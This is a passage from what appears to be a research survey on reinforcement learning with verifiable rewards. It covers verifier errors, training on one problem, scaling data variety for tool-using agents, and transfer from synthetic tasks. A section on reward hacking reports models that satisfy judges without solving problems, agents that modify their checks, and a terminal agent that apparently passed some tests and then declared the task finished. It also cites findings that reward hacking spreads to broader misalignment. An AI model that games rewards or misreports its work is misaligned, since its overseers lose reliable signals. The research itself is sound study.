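Gupta and Joshi try to reconcile the wider literature by proposing that the verifier's error rate matters less than whether the model can learn to trigger the errors. If the verifier always accepts a particular kind of incorrect response, the model can learn to produce it, whereas it can't learn to trigger a random flip.

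In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) tested how verifier errors affect training. They trained Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B to add and subtract decimal numbers, a Reasoning Gym task that a program can check perfectly. With correct rewards, accuracy rose from about 20% to about 90%. They then added different errors to the verifier and compared the results.

Random verifier errors mostly slowed learning rather than preventing it. A verifier that rejected correct answers in one common format had the same effect, because the models learned to use another format. When a verifier rejected nearly every correct answer at the start, the delay was longer, but the models still learned a style of answer it accepted.

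Predictable false positives did much more harm. When the verifier accepted any answer close to the right one, the models soon earned a reward on almost every attempt. The groups then gave no training signal, and accuracy stopped rising. Other versions of the verifier accepted any response with a particular feature unrelated to the sum. Gupta and Joshi report a final accuracy of 85.6% with a correct verifier, 64.3% when the verifier rewarded one such feature and 0.6% when it rewarded another.

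The starting error rate did not predict these outcomes. One comparison used two verifiers, one that accepted near misses on both sides of the right answer and one that accepted them on only one side. The one-sided verifier accepted fewer wrong answers but led to worse results, probably because it pushed the models towards consistently high or low estimates.

Two other measurements were more informative: how often the model produces the rewarded feature before training, and the average advantage that responses with the feature would earn from a correct verifier. Rewarding a common feature destroys the skill if the feature usually goes with wrong answers, but only stops progress early if it usually goes with right ones. A rare feature that goes with wrong answers tends to disappear.

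These errors were artificial, and ordinary tests may not cause the same problem. Zhang trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen coding model on 250 MBPP problems for 400 steps, with five runs using the original tests as the reward and five using the added tests. Reward during training was 8.4 points higher with the original tests, but on other problems the two versions differed by only 0.2 points, with an upper bound of 0.75.

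An audit of the 2,821 rewarded programs that failed the added tests found that 48% were definitely wrong. Most of the others failed because the added tests were faulty or demanded something the problem did not. The share of such programs among the rewarded ones did not grow during training, and it did not grow in two other model families either. The untrained model already wrote programs with the same wrong outputs, so training appears to have left these mistakes in place instead of teaching the model to make them. Larger models or longer runs might behave differently.

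This supports the idea that models do not always learn to exploit a persistent false positive. However, researchers risk circular reasoning if they call an error exploitable only after training has failed. Egashira and colleagues' two measurements avoid this, but the second requires a correct verifier, which most developers lack.

Zhu and Kang's wrong labels are also hard to classify. Gupta and Joshi place them among the errors that a model can't exploit, but the model earned 149% more reward on those labels than on correct ones because they matched answers it already tended to give. The damage also rose steadily with the share of wrong labels. The kind of error probably determines what can go wrong, while the error rate determines how much is lost within each kind. A low false-positive rate is reassuring only if the errors have no common feature for the model to learn.

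### Differences between models and domains

*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* replaced some reference answers with the model's most frequent wrong answer. Having up to 30% of labels wrong made little difference in most combinations of model and subject tested. Qwen models kept their gains in mathematics and science with up to 70% of labels wrong. Llama models in the same subjects, and Qwen models on graph puzzles, did clearly worse once 50% of labels were wrong.

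Previous training seems to explain this better than model family does. The Qwen models had been trained on a lot of mathematics, but probably on few graph puzzles. On mathematics, Llama's training reward rose almost as fast with wrong labels as with correct ones, a sign that it was memorising answers. After the researchers trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on extra mathematical text and then on worked examples of reasoning, reinforcement learning improved it even with 70% of the labels wrong.

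This is a higher tolerance than Zhu and Kang found, even though both groups used the model's own wrong answers. Mislabelling could explain part of the difference. If some of the "wrong" answers were right, as in the dataset that Zhu and Kang cleaned, the true error rate was lower than stated.

Random reward errors also affect some models much more than others. In one study that Gupta and Joshi describe, Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0% on MATH-500 when the rewards were flipped on 40% of questions, compared with 75.9% without flips. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% were flipped, although a $J$ of 0.4 should only have slowed its learning. The error rate one model tolerates is therefore a poor guide to what another will tolerate, and 44 of the 46 training studies in the survey used a Qwen model.

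### Reward hacking

*Reward hacking* means that a model earns more reward without doing the task better. It has occurred with ordinary verifiers as well as deliberately faulty ones. In one experiment from Gupta and Joshi's survey, a language model judged mathematics answers, and 5 of 10 training runs collapsed into responses that satisfied the judge without solving the problems. An agent that can modify the check itself may also try to earn reward that way, and later attempts may succeed even if early ones fail.

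A model can also learn reward hacking from its teacher. In another experiment, six models first learned to copy a different model's solutions, 1.2% of which contained hacking. Two of the six began hacking within 100 steps of reinforcement learning. Pipelines that use a stronger model's solutions as hints or demonstrations should therefore check them with something more reliable than the training reward.

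The effects may extend beyond the task. In 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that a model that learns to hack its rewards can become misaligned more broadly. Zhang cites this finding but notes that the wrong programs in the MBPP experiment looked like honest attempts and involved no cheating. Weak tests alone may not cause the same broader misalignment, but the experiment did not examine this.

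### Checks that a developer can run

The easiest check is to run each reference solution through its own verifier. This would have exposed the model-written tests that rejected the correct repair. For answer matchers, it helps to test several equivalent forms of each answer, since a matcher can accept the stored form and reject the others. But this check doesn't detect verifiers that accept wrong solutions, and it misses wrong reference answers because they match themselves.

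Solutions known to be wrong, like the keyboard order in the shop example, can reveal false positives, and the untrained model is a good source of realistic wrong solutions. Before training, Zhang sampled 16 solutions to each MBPP problem and, among those that passed the original tests, measured the share that failed the added ones. This share predicted quite well which tasks would later reward such programs (rank correlation 0.80). On the tasks this check flagged, 46% of the rewarded programs failed the added tests, compared with 2% on the rest. According to Gupta and Joshi, repairing the 18 worst sets of tests would remove about half of these false positives.

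Few samples pass on a hard task, so finding no wrong solutions in such an audit can be very weak evidence that the reward is correct. If four solutions pass and none is wrong, the true share of wrong solutions among those that pass could still be as high as 60%. The result also depends on how hard the developer searches. In the search for wrong repairs on SWE-bench Verified, one attempt per task found a wrong repair for 18.4% of tasks, and repeated attempts found one for 28.5%.

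A second verifier can recover right answers that the first one rejects. One system in the survey rechecks only the rejected answers, using a model with 1.5 billion parameters. This raised scores by 2.6 to 2.8 points and made each training step 6% longer. The system doesn't recheck accepted answers, so false positives remain, and the second model may add more. Adding judges helps less than their number suggests because they tend to make the same mistakes. Nine leading models together provided about as much information as two independent votes. Combining different methods, such as a program and a model, works better than combining several similar models.

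People still have to decide what counts as right. Their time is best spent checking accepted answers to hard tasks, 70% of which were wrong in the worked example. Checking even 20 of those would expose the problem. Rare faults are much harder to find this way. If 1% of tasks are faulty, a random sample of 100 has a 37% chance of containing none. Human judgement also needs clear rules. In Zhang's audit, the share of programs counted as definitely wrong fell from 69% to 60% and then to 48% as the rules became more precise.

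All these measurements use the model's answers from before training, and those answers change as it trains. In one study, a judge without reference answers rejected 68% of the wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% of those from a strong one. A developer should therefore repeat the audit on the current model's answers, and regularly score its answers to a fixed set of tasks with the most reliable verifier available. If the training reward rises while this score falls, the model is probably exploiting an error in the reward.

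Such re-audits can come too late. In Egashira and colleagues' experiment with near misses, the false-positive rate was close to 100% by about step 50, so auditing every 100 steps would not have prevented this. Using a correct verifier for one training step in ten was enough to get past a plateau, but preventing a collapse required using it every second step, and the models usually kept the unwanted habit anyway. A re-audit also can't reveal a mistake that the more reliable verifier makes too, for example because both verifiers use the same wrong answer key.

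## How many tasks, how many kinds and how much repetition

Once the rewards are reliable, a developer can spend the remaining budget on new tasks, new kinds of task or more attempts at old ones. Some experiments suggest that very few tasks are enough. *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports the most extreme result, in which training a model on one mathematics problem nearly matched training it on 1,209.

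### Training on one problem

One of their problems gives the pressure $P$ of wind on a sail as $P = kAV^3$, where $A$ is the sail's area and $V$ is the wind speed. One given case fixes $k$ at 1/256, and the task is to find the wind speed that puts 32 pounds of pressure on 4 square feet of sail. The answer is the cube root of 2,048, or about 12.7, but the dataset lists 12.8. Before training, the model answered 12.7 in 58% of 128 attempts and 12.8 in 6%, so it could already carry out almost all of the solution steps.

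The model was Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which Alibaba had trained heavily on mathematics. Wang and colleagues filled each batch with 128 copies of the problem and drew 8 rollouts for each copy, or 1,024 per step. They tested the model on MATH-500 and five other mathematics benchmarks.

| Training set | MATH-500 | Average of six benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.0% | 17.6% |
| The sail problem | 72.8% | 35.0% |
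| One geometry problem | 73.6% | 35.7% |
| Both | 74.8% | 36.6% |
| 1,209 problems, including these two | 73.6% | 35.9% |

Each score comes from the checkpoint with the best average on these same benchmarks, which inflates the scores in every trained row. Selecting the two problems also required a 500-step training run on all 1,209, because the selection rule ranks problems by how much the model's accuracy on them varies during training. The exact choice mattered little, though. Of the 14 problems that Wang and colleagues trained on one at a time, 12 raised the MATH-500 score by at least 28 points. The two exceptions were a problem with a wrong answer key and one that the model almost never solved.

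The model was solving the sail problem on nearly every attempt before step 100, but its benchmark average rose another 3.4 points by step 1,540. Some groups still provided a training signal because the training objective included a small bonus for varied output, which caused occasional mistakes. At a pass rate of 99%, about 8% of groups of eight attempts contain a mistake, so roughly ten of the 128 groups in each step are useful. Without the bonus, the model improved little after step 150.

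The model began to overfit after about 1,400 steps (1.4 million attempts) on the sail problem and about 1,800 steps on the geometry problem. Its answers to the training problem then mixed correct calculation with meaningless text in several languages, but its answers to the test problems stayed readable. Its MATH-500 score was still 74% at step 1,860.

The run on the sail problem alone took about as much compute to reach its peak as the run on 1,209 problems. They peaked at steps 1,540 and 1,560 respectively, with the same number of rollouts per step. By then the larger set had also been through about 165 passes, so the experiment compares extreme repetition with heavy repetition. It gives little evidence about how either would compare with a steady supply of fresh problems.

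### One engineered problem against thousands

If training on one problem can improve a model so much, it may be worth designing a better problem. *One Sample to Rule Them All* calls this approach *polymath learning*. Strong models, including OpenAI's o3, wrote roughly 500 problems that each combine physics, chemistry and biology. Another model listed the mathematical skills each problem requires, and the problem with the widest range of skills became the only training example.

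The winning problem describes a piece of DNA with 11 base pairs, eight held together by three hydrogen bonds each and three by two. The solver must find how many photons of violet light would supply enough energy to break all the hydrogen bonds in one molecule. This requires counting the 30 bonds, converting their energy from a per-mole to a per-molecule value, and dividing by the energy of one photon.

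The stored answer, 2, appears to be wrong. With the constants in the problem, the bonds require 9.963 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules and two photons supply 9.939 × 10⁻¹⁹, which is about 0.24% too little, so the minimum is three. The stored answer came from agreement between several models, which may all have rounded 2.005 photons down to 2.

Training on this problem still worked. The table gives scores for Qwen2.5-7B, a general base model, after 140 steps on one problem or after training on a larger set. The single natural problems came from seven branches of school mathematics.

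| Training set | Mathematics | Physics | Biology | Average of eight subject groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.4% | 4.4% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| One natural problem (range of seven) | 15.5–38.8% | 9.9–19.9% | 46.6–55.1% | 23.8–29.2% |
| The engineered problem | 38.3% | 20.6% | 54.2% | 30.8% |
| 1,389 selected mathematics problems | 38.0% | 11.6% | 48.3% | 25.0% |
| The MATH training set, about 8,000 problems | 37.2% | 12.8% | 31.4% | 19.5% |

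The engineered problem beat the best natural one by only 1.6 points on average. It beat the MATH set by 11.3 points with GRPO but by 4.1 with PPO, so part of the larger gap depends on the training algorithm. On mathematics, the single engineered problem and the thousands in the MATH set produced nearly equal scores.

The rise in the biology score from 5.1% to 54% can't all be new ability in the subject. Much of the test material outside mathematics is multiple-choice with up to ten options, where random guessing would score around 10%. The untrained model scored below that level, which suggests that it often failed to give an answer the grader could read.

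### Teaching a skill or bringing one out

These results may mean that training taught the model a new skill, or that it brought out a skill the model already had from earlier training. If training taught a new skill, gains should be largest in the subject of the training problem, a wrong answer key should hurt performance, and adding new problems should keep improving the model. If it brought out an existing skill, almost any problem the model can sometimes solve should work, methods that use fewer resources should recover much of the gain, and a model that already uses its abilities well should improve very little.

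Wang and colleagues tried several simpler methods on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. One put the sail problem and a worked solution in the prompt, with no training. Another rewarded any response whose final answer the verifier could parse, whether or not the answer was correct.

| Treatment | Average of six benchmarks |
|---|---|
| None | 17.6% |
| The sail problem with a worked solution in the prompt | 25.5% |
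| Training on the sail problem, reward for a readable answer | 29.2% |
| Training on "Calculate the cube root of 2,048", reward for the right answer | 30.0% |
| Training on the sail problem, reward for the right answer | 35.0% |

Rewarding readable answers produced two-thirds of the gain. Before training, the model put its answer in the required box in only 60% of its MATH-500 responses, and about 40% of responses ended in repetition. With the 7-billion-parameter version, putting the worked solution in the prompt raised the average score from 22.4% to 37.4%. Training on the same problem raised it to 40.2%, so the prompt alone produced more than four-fifths of the gain from training.

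Other results support this. An instruction-trained version of the small model improved only from 35.6% to 37.1% with one problem and to 38.2% with 1,209. The subject of the training problem also poorly predicted where the model improved. After training on one number theory problem, the model scored 66% on the number theory part of MATH-500, compared with 82% after training on a precalculus problem.

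Rewarding correct answers added another 5.8 points, so readable answers explain only part of the gain. The content of the problem also mattered, since training on the cube root alone did much worse than training on the full sail problem. When Wang and colleagues changed the stored answer to 4, a wrong value that the model could learn to produce, its best MATH-500 score fell from 74.8% to 57.0%. With an absurd value that the model never produced, the score fell only to 64.4%. As in the experiments on faulty verifiers, an error did more damage when the model could learn to earn reward from it.

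The evidence favours the second reading for these models but does not rule out the first. The model may, for example, become more reliable at steps it previously got right only sometimes. The benchmarks may also have appeared in Qwen's earlier training data, which would make correct answers unusually easy to elicit. Neither explanation gives much reason to expect one problem to teach a skill the model has never shown.

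The result is also weaker on other models. The table shows the average score over the six benchmarks after training on the sail problem, the 16 problems ranked highest by the selection rule, or the full set.

| Model | Before | 1 problem | 16 problems | 1,209 problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 22.4% | 40.2% | 42.5% | 42.8% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, without the extra mathematics | 2.0% | 15.0% | 21.0% | 22.0% |
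| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 37.4% | 44.3% | 47.9% | 49.1% |

On the last two models, one problem produced about 60–65% of the full set's gain and 16 produced at least 90%. Which 16 problems were used made some difference, as the first model scored 40.2% with a random 16, no better than with the sail problem alone. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct gained little from any set, rising from 17.5% to 19.0% with one problem and 19.8% with all of them.

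Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Resource-Efficient Reinforcement for Reasoning Large Language Models via Dynamic One-Shot Policy Refinement*, also found that 16 problems were enough. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on 8, 16, 128, 256 and 1,209 problems. The runs with 16 or more ended at nearly the same accuracy on two mathematics benchmarks, and the run with 8 ended lower. That lower result is hard to reconcile with Wang and colleagues' success with one problem, unless the choice of problems or the training settings explains the difference.

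Their paper also proves that reducing the gap to the best policy from $\epsilon$ to $\epsilon'$ takes a number of steps proportional to $\ln(\epsilon/\epsilon')$. Cutting a gap of 40 points to 5 would take only 1.5 times as many steps as cutting it to 10. But the proof assumes that each step uses an unbiased sample from the whole range of tasks, so it bounds the number of training steps and does not establish how few distinct tasks would be enough.

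Zhang and colleagues then reduce the number of rollouts. Their method attempts each of the $K$ tasks in a batch once, picks the task with the most variable past rewards and the least certain output, and generates a full group of $G$ rollouts for it. With 128 tasks and groups of 8, a step takes 8 + 127 = 135 rollouts instead of 1,024. But each step learns from one group instead of up to 128, so the reduction in rollouts per useful group is smaller than the reduction per step.

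### Repeating a set at a fixed volume

These experiments change the number of distinct problems without asking how much each extra repetition costs. Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, tested that directly. They kept the total volume of training fixed and changed the number of times each problem appeared:

$$D_{\text{unique}} \times \tau = D_{\text{total}}$$

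Here $\tau$ is the number of times each problem is used. If the total were 50,000 problems, counting repeats, a run with $\tau = 25$ would use 2,000 distinct problems and a run with $\tau = 100$ would use 500. Each smaller set had the same spread of difficulty as the full set, and every pass went from easy problems to hard ones.

The error rate on 500 held-out mathematics problems did not increase significantly with up to 25 repetitions, but the model clearly overfitted at 100. The limit therefore lies between the two, at least for this kind of problem. A test of 500 problems has a standard error of about two percentage points, so a small increase in the error rate at 25 repetitions could have gone unnoticed.

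Repeating problems does less harm in reinforcement learning than in training on written solutions, because the model produces new attempts on every pass. Its policy has changed since the last pass, so its mistakes differ too. A repeated problem becomes less useful mainly as more of its groups of attempts receive identical rewards, which provide no training signal.

The sail problem appeared about 180,000 times before the model overfitted. This doesn't necessarily contradict a limit below 100, because the two studies made different comparisons. Tan and colleagues compared repeated problems with fresh ones, whereas Wang and colleagues compared one repeated problem with 1,209 repeated ones. The larger set produced no significant improvement after step 1,000, or about 106 passes through the set. Much of the gain from the sail problem also came from better presentation of answers, which doesn't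 require many different problems.

Tan and colleagues also measured what more training is worth. For a model with $N$ billion parameters trained on $D$ problems, the error rate $L$ follows

$$\log L = -k(N)\,\log D + E(N), \qquad k(N) = \frac{K_{\max}}{1 + N_0/N}$$

The slope $k$ measures how quickly errors fall as the number of problems grows, and $E$ sets the starting level. The slope rises with model size but levels off towards $K_{\max}$. For Qwen2.5 base models, one fit gives $K_{\max} = 0.163$ and $N_0 = 17$. A model with 7 billion parameters then has a slope of about 0.048, so doubling the number of problems removes about 3% of its remaining errors. For a model with 32 billion parameters, doubling removes about 7%.

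If repeated problems are as useful as fresh ones for up to 25 passes, going through a set 25 times instead of once would remove about 14% of the smaller model's errors. That would be useful to a developer who can't obtain more tasks, although it requires 25 times as many rollouts.

Sampling several rollouts per problem is another form of repetition. With 7-billion-parameter models, groups of 32 rollouts gave lower error than groups of 4, 8 or 16 for a given number of problems. When compute was held equal, smaller groups did better at low budgets and larger groups at high ones. A developer with few tasks and plenty of compute should therefore try larger groups as well as more passes over the tasks.

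### SynthAPI: four controls on variety

The repetition study used only mathematical problems, so it can't show when a new kind of task is worth more than another task of a familiar kind. Variety seemed to help in earlier experiments, such as Zeng and colleagues' with sets of up to 256 puzzle environments and Sancaktar and colleagues' comparison of one programming environment with four. Neither provides a rule for dividing a budget between new kinds of task and more tasks of familiar kinds. Szot, Abnar and colleagues at Apple looked for such a rule in *Scaling Laws for Tool-Use Agents via Controllable Environment Synthesis* (2026), using SynthAPI, a pipeline that generates apps and tasks for tool-using agents.

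Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro writes each app from scratch. It lists what a user can do in the app, such as returning a purchase, then writes the database structure and the Python functions that act as the agent's tools. For each task, it writes an instruction, a verifier, a starting database and a program that solves the task. The pipeline keeps the task only if the verifier rejects the starting database and accepts the result of the solution, which is the same minimum that *UI-Mate* sets.

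Four settings control the data:

- $A$ is the number of apps. There are up to 64, with a median of 144 tools each.
- $T$ is the number of task instructions per app.
- $S$ is the number of starting databases per instruction. "Buy a red mug" can begin with different products, prices and account details.
- $D$ is the number of batches of data in each database. The first batch contains what the task needs, and the others add distractors, such as similar products and old orders.

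The total number of tasks is $N = A \cdot T \cdot S$. Distractors make the tasks harder without changing their number.

Szot and colleagues generated 458,752 tasks and trained 849 models on different selections from them. The models came from Alibaba's Qwen3.5 family and had 2, 4, 9 or 27 billion parameters. The main score combines results on AppWorld, a test of everyday tasks in simulated apps, with results on four new SynthAPI apps. It is scaled so that 0 is the model's score before training and 1 is the best score any trained model reached.

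The best mix of apps, databases and distractor data depended on the number of tasks. For the 9-billion-parameter model, 8 apps were best with 64 to 512 tasks, and 64 apps were clearly best from 4,096 tasks onwards. One database per instruction was best up to about 512 tasks, two up to about 4,096 and four beyond that. The largest amount of distractor data helped most when there were many tasks. Even 1,024 tasks per app used only about half of a typical app's tools, so the smaller sets of apps had not run out of tools to practise.

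### The fitted law

A single formula summarises these patterns:

$$\hat{P} = \sigma\big(c_0 + c_A \log_2(A \cdot S \cdot D)\big)\;\cdot\;\sigma\big(b_0 + b_T \log_2 T\big)^{\nu}$$

The function $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The first factor is a ceiling, the score the model would approach with unlimited tasks per app. It rises whenever the number of apps, databases or distractor batches doubles, and $c_A$ sets how fast. The second factor is the share of that ceiling the model reaches with $T$ tasks per app. It grows at a rate set by $b_T$, and $\nu$ adjusts the shape of the curve. The constants $c_0$ and $b_0$ set the starting level of each factor.

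For the 9-billion-parameter model, the fitted values are $c_0 = -0.25$, $c_A = 0.236$, $b_0 = -0.41$, $b_T = 0.495$ and $\nu = 1.46$. With one database per instruction and two batches of data, they give these predictions:

| Tasks | Apps × tasks per app | Ceiling | Share reached | Predicted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 8 × 64 | 0.67 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| 512 | 64 × 8 | 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.52 |
| 4,096 | 8 × 512 | 0.67 | 0.97 | 0.65 |
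| 4,096 | 64 × 64 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.72 |

Spreading 512 tasks over 64 apps leaves only eight per app, which gives the model too little practice with each to benefit from the higher performance ceiling. With 4,096 tasks, a model trained on the smaller set of apps is close to its ceiling, so more tasks of the same kind add little. The formula predicts that the two choices perform equally well at a little over 1,000 tasks.

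To test the law, Szot and colleagues fitted it without the quarter of runs that used the most compute, then predicted those runs' scores. The average error was 0.029, on runs with up to 16 times the compute of any in the fit. A formula that used only the number of tasks had an error of 0.171. The law's small error is better evidence for it than this comparison, because the experiment deliberately varied the composition of the data at the same number of tasks, which the simpler formula cannot account for.

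The individual terms are less reliable. The formula multiplies $A$, $S$ and $D$, so it assumes that doubling any of them raises the ceiling equally. The fitted values also vary widely between models, with $\nu$ at 20 for the smallest and 0.05 for the largest. The law is more useful for comparing recipes at one model size than for explaining why they differ.

### Two recipes for 32,768 tasks

Szot and colleagues then compared two datasets with the same number of tasks. One has many instructions for each app, and the other has fewer instructions but more apps, databases and distractors. The predictions below come from applying the law to the 9-billion-parameter model.

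| | Many tasks per app | More variety |
|---|---|---|
| Apps ($A$) | 32 | 64 |
| Tasks per app ($T$) | 1,024 | 128 |
| Databases per task ($S$) | 1 | 4 |
| Batches of data ($D$) | 2 | 4 |
| Total ($A \cdot T \cdot S$) | 32,768 | 32,768 |
| Predicted ceiling | 0.76 | 0.89 |
| Share of ceiling reached | 0.98 | 0.93 |
| Predicted score | 0.75 | 0.83 |

The varied recipe loses little by using an eighth as many instructions per app, and its ceiling is much higher. Under the law, about a quarter of its predicted advantage comes from the extra distractors, which a developer could add to the first recipe without creating more tasks.

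The next table shows the actual success rates. Each cell gives the rate for the untrained model, then for the recipe with many tasks per app, then for the recipe with more variety. ASTRA-Bench tests personal assistants that must use information about their user, and BFCL tests tool use over several turns.

| Benchmark | 4 billion parameters | 9 billion | 27 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| AppWorld, harder tasks | 14.7 / 38.4 / 45.0% | 26.4 / 53.0 / 56.2% | 61.5 / 73.8 / 74.1% |
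| ASTRA-Bench | 57.4 / 71.1 / 72.3% | 71.8 / 74.2 / 75.5% | 80.2 / 77.3 / 79.3% |
| BFCL | 27.3 / 44.9 / 48.8% | 39.3 / 47.5 / 49.9% | 54.4 / 59.6 / 61.5% |
| New SynthAPI apps | 0.3 / 51.3 / 56.0% | 1.5 / 56.0 / 63.0% | 20.0 / 64.0 / 68.0% |

The varied recipe scored higher in all 12 comparisons. ASTRA-Bench and BFCL are the fairest tests because they were not used to fit the law, and on them its advantage was 1.2 to 3.9 points. For the two smaller models, that is usually much less than the gain from training on either recipe's dataset. The largest model scored lower on ASTRA-Bench after training on either dataset than it did before. On AppWorld's easier tasks, the 4-billion-parameter model's score also fell, from 47.5% to 39.3% with many tasks per app and to 47.0% with more variety.

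The number of tasks also mattered, so a better composition does not replace a much larger dataset. Training for four passes on all 458,752 tasks, 14 times as many, raised the 9-billion-parameter model from 56.2% to 77.0% on AppWorld's harder tasks.

The pattern may hold outside this pipeline. Szot and colleagues repeated the comparison of apps and tasks on SimSAT, a dataset in which a language model simulates the tools' responses. Fewer apps were generally better with up to 512 tasks, but 32 apps were better than 16 with 1,024 tasks. They did not repeat the tests of databases or distractors.

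### What imitation leaves unproved

The 849 models learned by imitation because reinforcement learning would have taken too much compute to repeat for every setting. A stronger model, GLM-5.2, made up to four attempts at each task, and the smaller models learned to reproduce its first successful attempt. The pipeline dropped any task on which all four attempts failed. The law therefore describes how imitation improves with more varied data. It is not known whether RLVR follows the same curve, and there are several reasons why it might not.

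In imitation, every task comes with a successful example, so a model can learn from a task that it would always fail on its own. With GRPO, the same task would give no training signal, because every attempt in a group would get the same reward. Distractors make this problem worse by lowering the pass rate, so a setting of $D = 4$ that improves imitation could leave a weak policy with almost no signal under GRPO.

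Repetition also works differently in imitation and reinforcement learning. In imitation, a second pass shows the model the same text, which may be one reason new databases were so valuable. Repeated tasks stay useful for longer in reinforcement learning, so extra databases might add less there. But they might add more if repeated practice on one database lets the policy memorise which product to buy.

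Finally, the smaller models learned from a stronger one, GLM-5.2, which could provide methods that they would never have found by themselves. The varied recipe is a good candidate for reinforcement learning, but it still needs to be tested there.

### Dividing a small or a large budget

A developer with up to a few hundred tasks should first try a worked example in the prompt and a short training run that rewards only readable answers. If these give most of the gain, the model already has the skill, and writing thousands of tasks to bring it out would waste money. For mathematics, 16 well-chosen problems are a safer start than one, since training on them gave results close to those from the full set on every Qwen model tested. About 25 passes are reasonable, with a held-out test to show when to stop.

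For agents, the SynthAPI results favour concentrating a small budget on a few apps. An agent is likely to learn more from eight apps with 64 tasks each than from 64 apps with eight tasks each. This assumes that the agent will later work in apps broadly like those it practised on.

Once there are several thousand tasks, adding new apps should take priority over adding more tasks to existing apps. In the fit for the 9-billion-parameter model, 128 tasks per app already reach 93% of the ceiling, and 1,024 reach 98%. After that, changing the starting data of existing tasks adds variety with little work, because the instruction and often the verifier can stay the same.

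However, the study measures its budget only in tasks, so it leaves out the work of building a new app. Writing and testing an app with more than a hundred working tools takes far more effort than writing another instruction for an existing app. A developer should account for this effort when comparing the two options, then try both on a small scale with the intended reinforcement learning method. The share of groups with both successes and failures will show early on whether the added variety has made the tasks too hard.

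## Whether skills learned on generated tasks carry over

The model will eventually have to work on tasks from elsewhere, however varied the generated tasks are. A rising training score doesn't show whether it will do better on those outside tasks, because three different failures can also raise the score.

A model trained on 500 of the route puzzles, with maps of up to 13 towns, may simply memorise the routes. It may learn a method that works on small maps in the generator's usual wording but fails with 20 towns, or when the roads become flights. Or it may learn a shortcut. If the generator printed the roads in the order it adds them, with the valid route before the decoys, the model could answer every puzzle by copying the first few roads in the prompt. The verifier would be right to accept these answers, but the shortcut would fail on real maps, which don't list their roads this way.

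Held-out scores can tell these failures apart:

| What the model learned | New maps from the same program | The same maps with the roads shuffled | Maps from another source |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 500 routes | No gain | No gain | No gain |
| The generator's habits | Gain | Gain | No gain |
| The shortcut | Gain | No gain | No gain |
| A general method | Gain | Gain | Gain |

New maps from the same program detect only memorisation, which mainly threatens developers who repeat a fixed set too often.

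*Learning Generalizable Behaviors for Terminal Agents* (Yao, Pang and colleagues, 2026) reports the shortcut pattern in command-line agents. Half of the reward depended on the share of tests passed and half on passing all of them. The training reward and the score on an evaluation from the same collection rose, but scores on outside benchmarks fell. The agent had probably learned to satisfy some of the tests and then declare the task finished.

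### From fictional worlds to real questions

The clearest evidence of transfer concerns *multi-hop* questions, which require combining facts from several documents. In *Learning from Synthetic Data Improves Multi-Hop Reasoning*, Kabra, Yin and colleagues (2026) trained models on questions from PhantomWiki, a program that generates fictional worlds of 25 people, with an article about each person. A typical question is "Who is the nephew of a friend of the person who likes birdwatching?" The prompt contains all 25 articles, and finding the answer can take up to nine steps.

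Separate models were also trained on arithmetic word problems, family trees, and puzzles about liars and truth-tellers. Each set had 10,000 questions, and the model saw each question only once, so it had little chance to memorise them. Remembering the invented facts could not have helped it answer real questions either.

The tests used 500 questions from each of five benchmarks built mostly from Wikipedia, with irrelevant passages mixed into the prompt. The main experiment trained four models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and all of them improved. The smallest, Qwen3-0.6B, gained the most. After training on PhantomWiki, its F1 score rose by 56% to 131%, depending on the benchmark. F1 gives partial credit for answers that overlap with the reference.

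Kabra and colleagues compared reinforcement learning with imitation on the arithmetic problems, which come with written solutions. HotpotQA is one of the five real benchmarks.

| Model | Training on arithmetic | New arithmetic problems | HotpotQA (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | None | 2% | 0.36 |
| | Imitation | 77% | 0.40 |
| | Reinforcement learning | 65% | 0.48 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | None | 14% | 0.59 |
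| | Imitation | 77% | 0.58 |
| | Reinforcement learning | 85% | 0.67 |

Imitating the written solutions raised the smaller model's arithmetic score by 75 points but barely changed its score on real questions, as expected if the model had learned the generator's habits. The solutions follow a rigid template that assigns a letter to every quantity, which helps little with reading an encyclopedia. Reinforcement learning scored only the final answer, so the model could keep its own way of reasoning.

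Some of the gain could still come from better presentation of answers. To check, Kabra and colleagues rewarded models only for putting an answer between the required tags. This raised Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct's HotpotQA score from 0.02 to 0.43, so most of that model's improvement there may have little to do with reasoning. The two Qwen3 models already used the tags, and the researchers attribute all of these models' improvement to combining facts. That fits the smaller model, which rose only from 0.36 to 0.38 when rewarded only for using the tags. But the larger one rose from 0.59 to 0.64, more than half of its gain from arithmetic training.

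The models' reasoning also improved. Two of the benchmarks list the intermediate answers to each question, and the models included these more often as training went on, although the reward did not depend on including them.

Transfer was less consistent in two further models with 4 and 7 billion parameters. Kabra and colleagues suspect this is because limited memory forced them to use 8 and 4 rollouts per question instead of 16. Fewer rollouts can't be the whole explanation, since Phi-4-mini-reasoning also has 4 billion parameters and improved with 8 rollouts. Training on real multi-hop questions worked better than training on fictional ones, so fictional questions are most useful where real ones are scarce.

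### From replica websites to live ones

Awadallah, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Fara-1.5*, also tested whether browsing skills learned on replica websites carry over to the live sites. A coding agent built working replicas of Allrecipes, Apple, Hugging Face and GitHub from recordings of people using the real sites, and people reviewed each replica over several rounds. GPT-5.4 then carried out tasks on the replicas, and a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model learned to imitate the successful attempts.

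| Training | Allrecipes | Apple | Hugging Face | GitHub | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other websites only | 87.5% | 68.8% | 59.5% | 75.6% | 73.4% |
| Replicas added | 92.5% | 81.3% | 73.0% | 85.4% | 83.4% |

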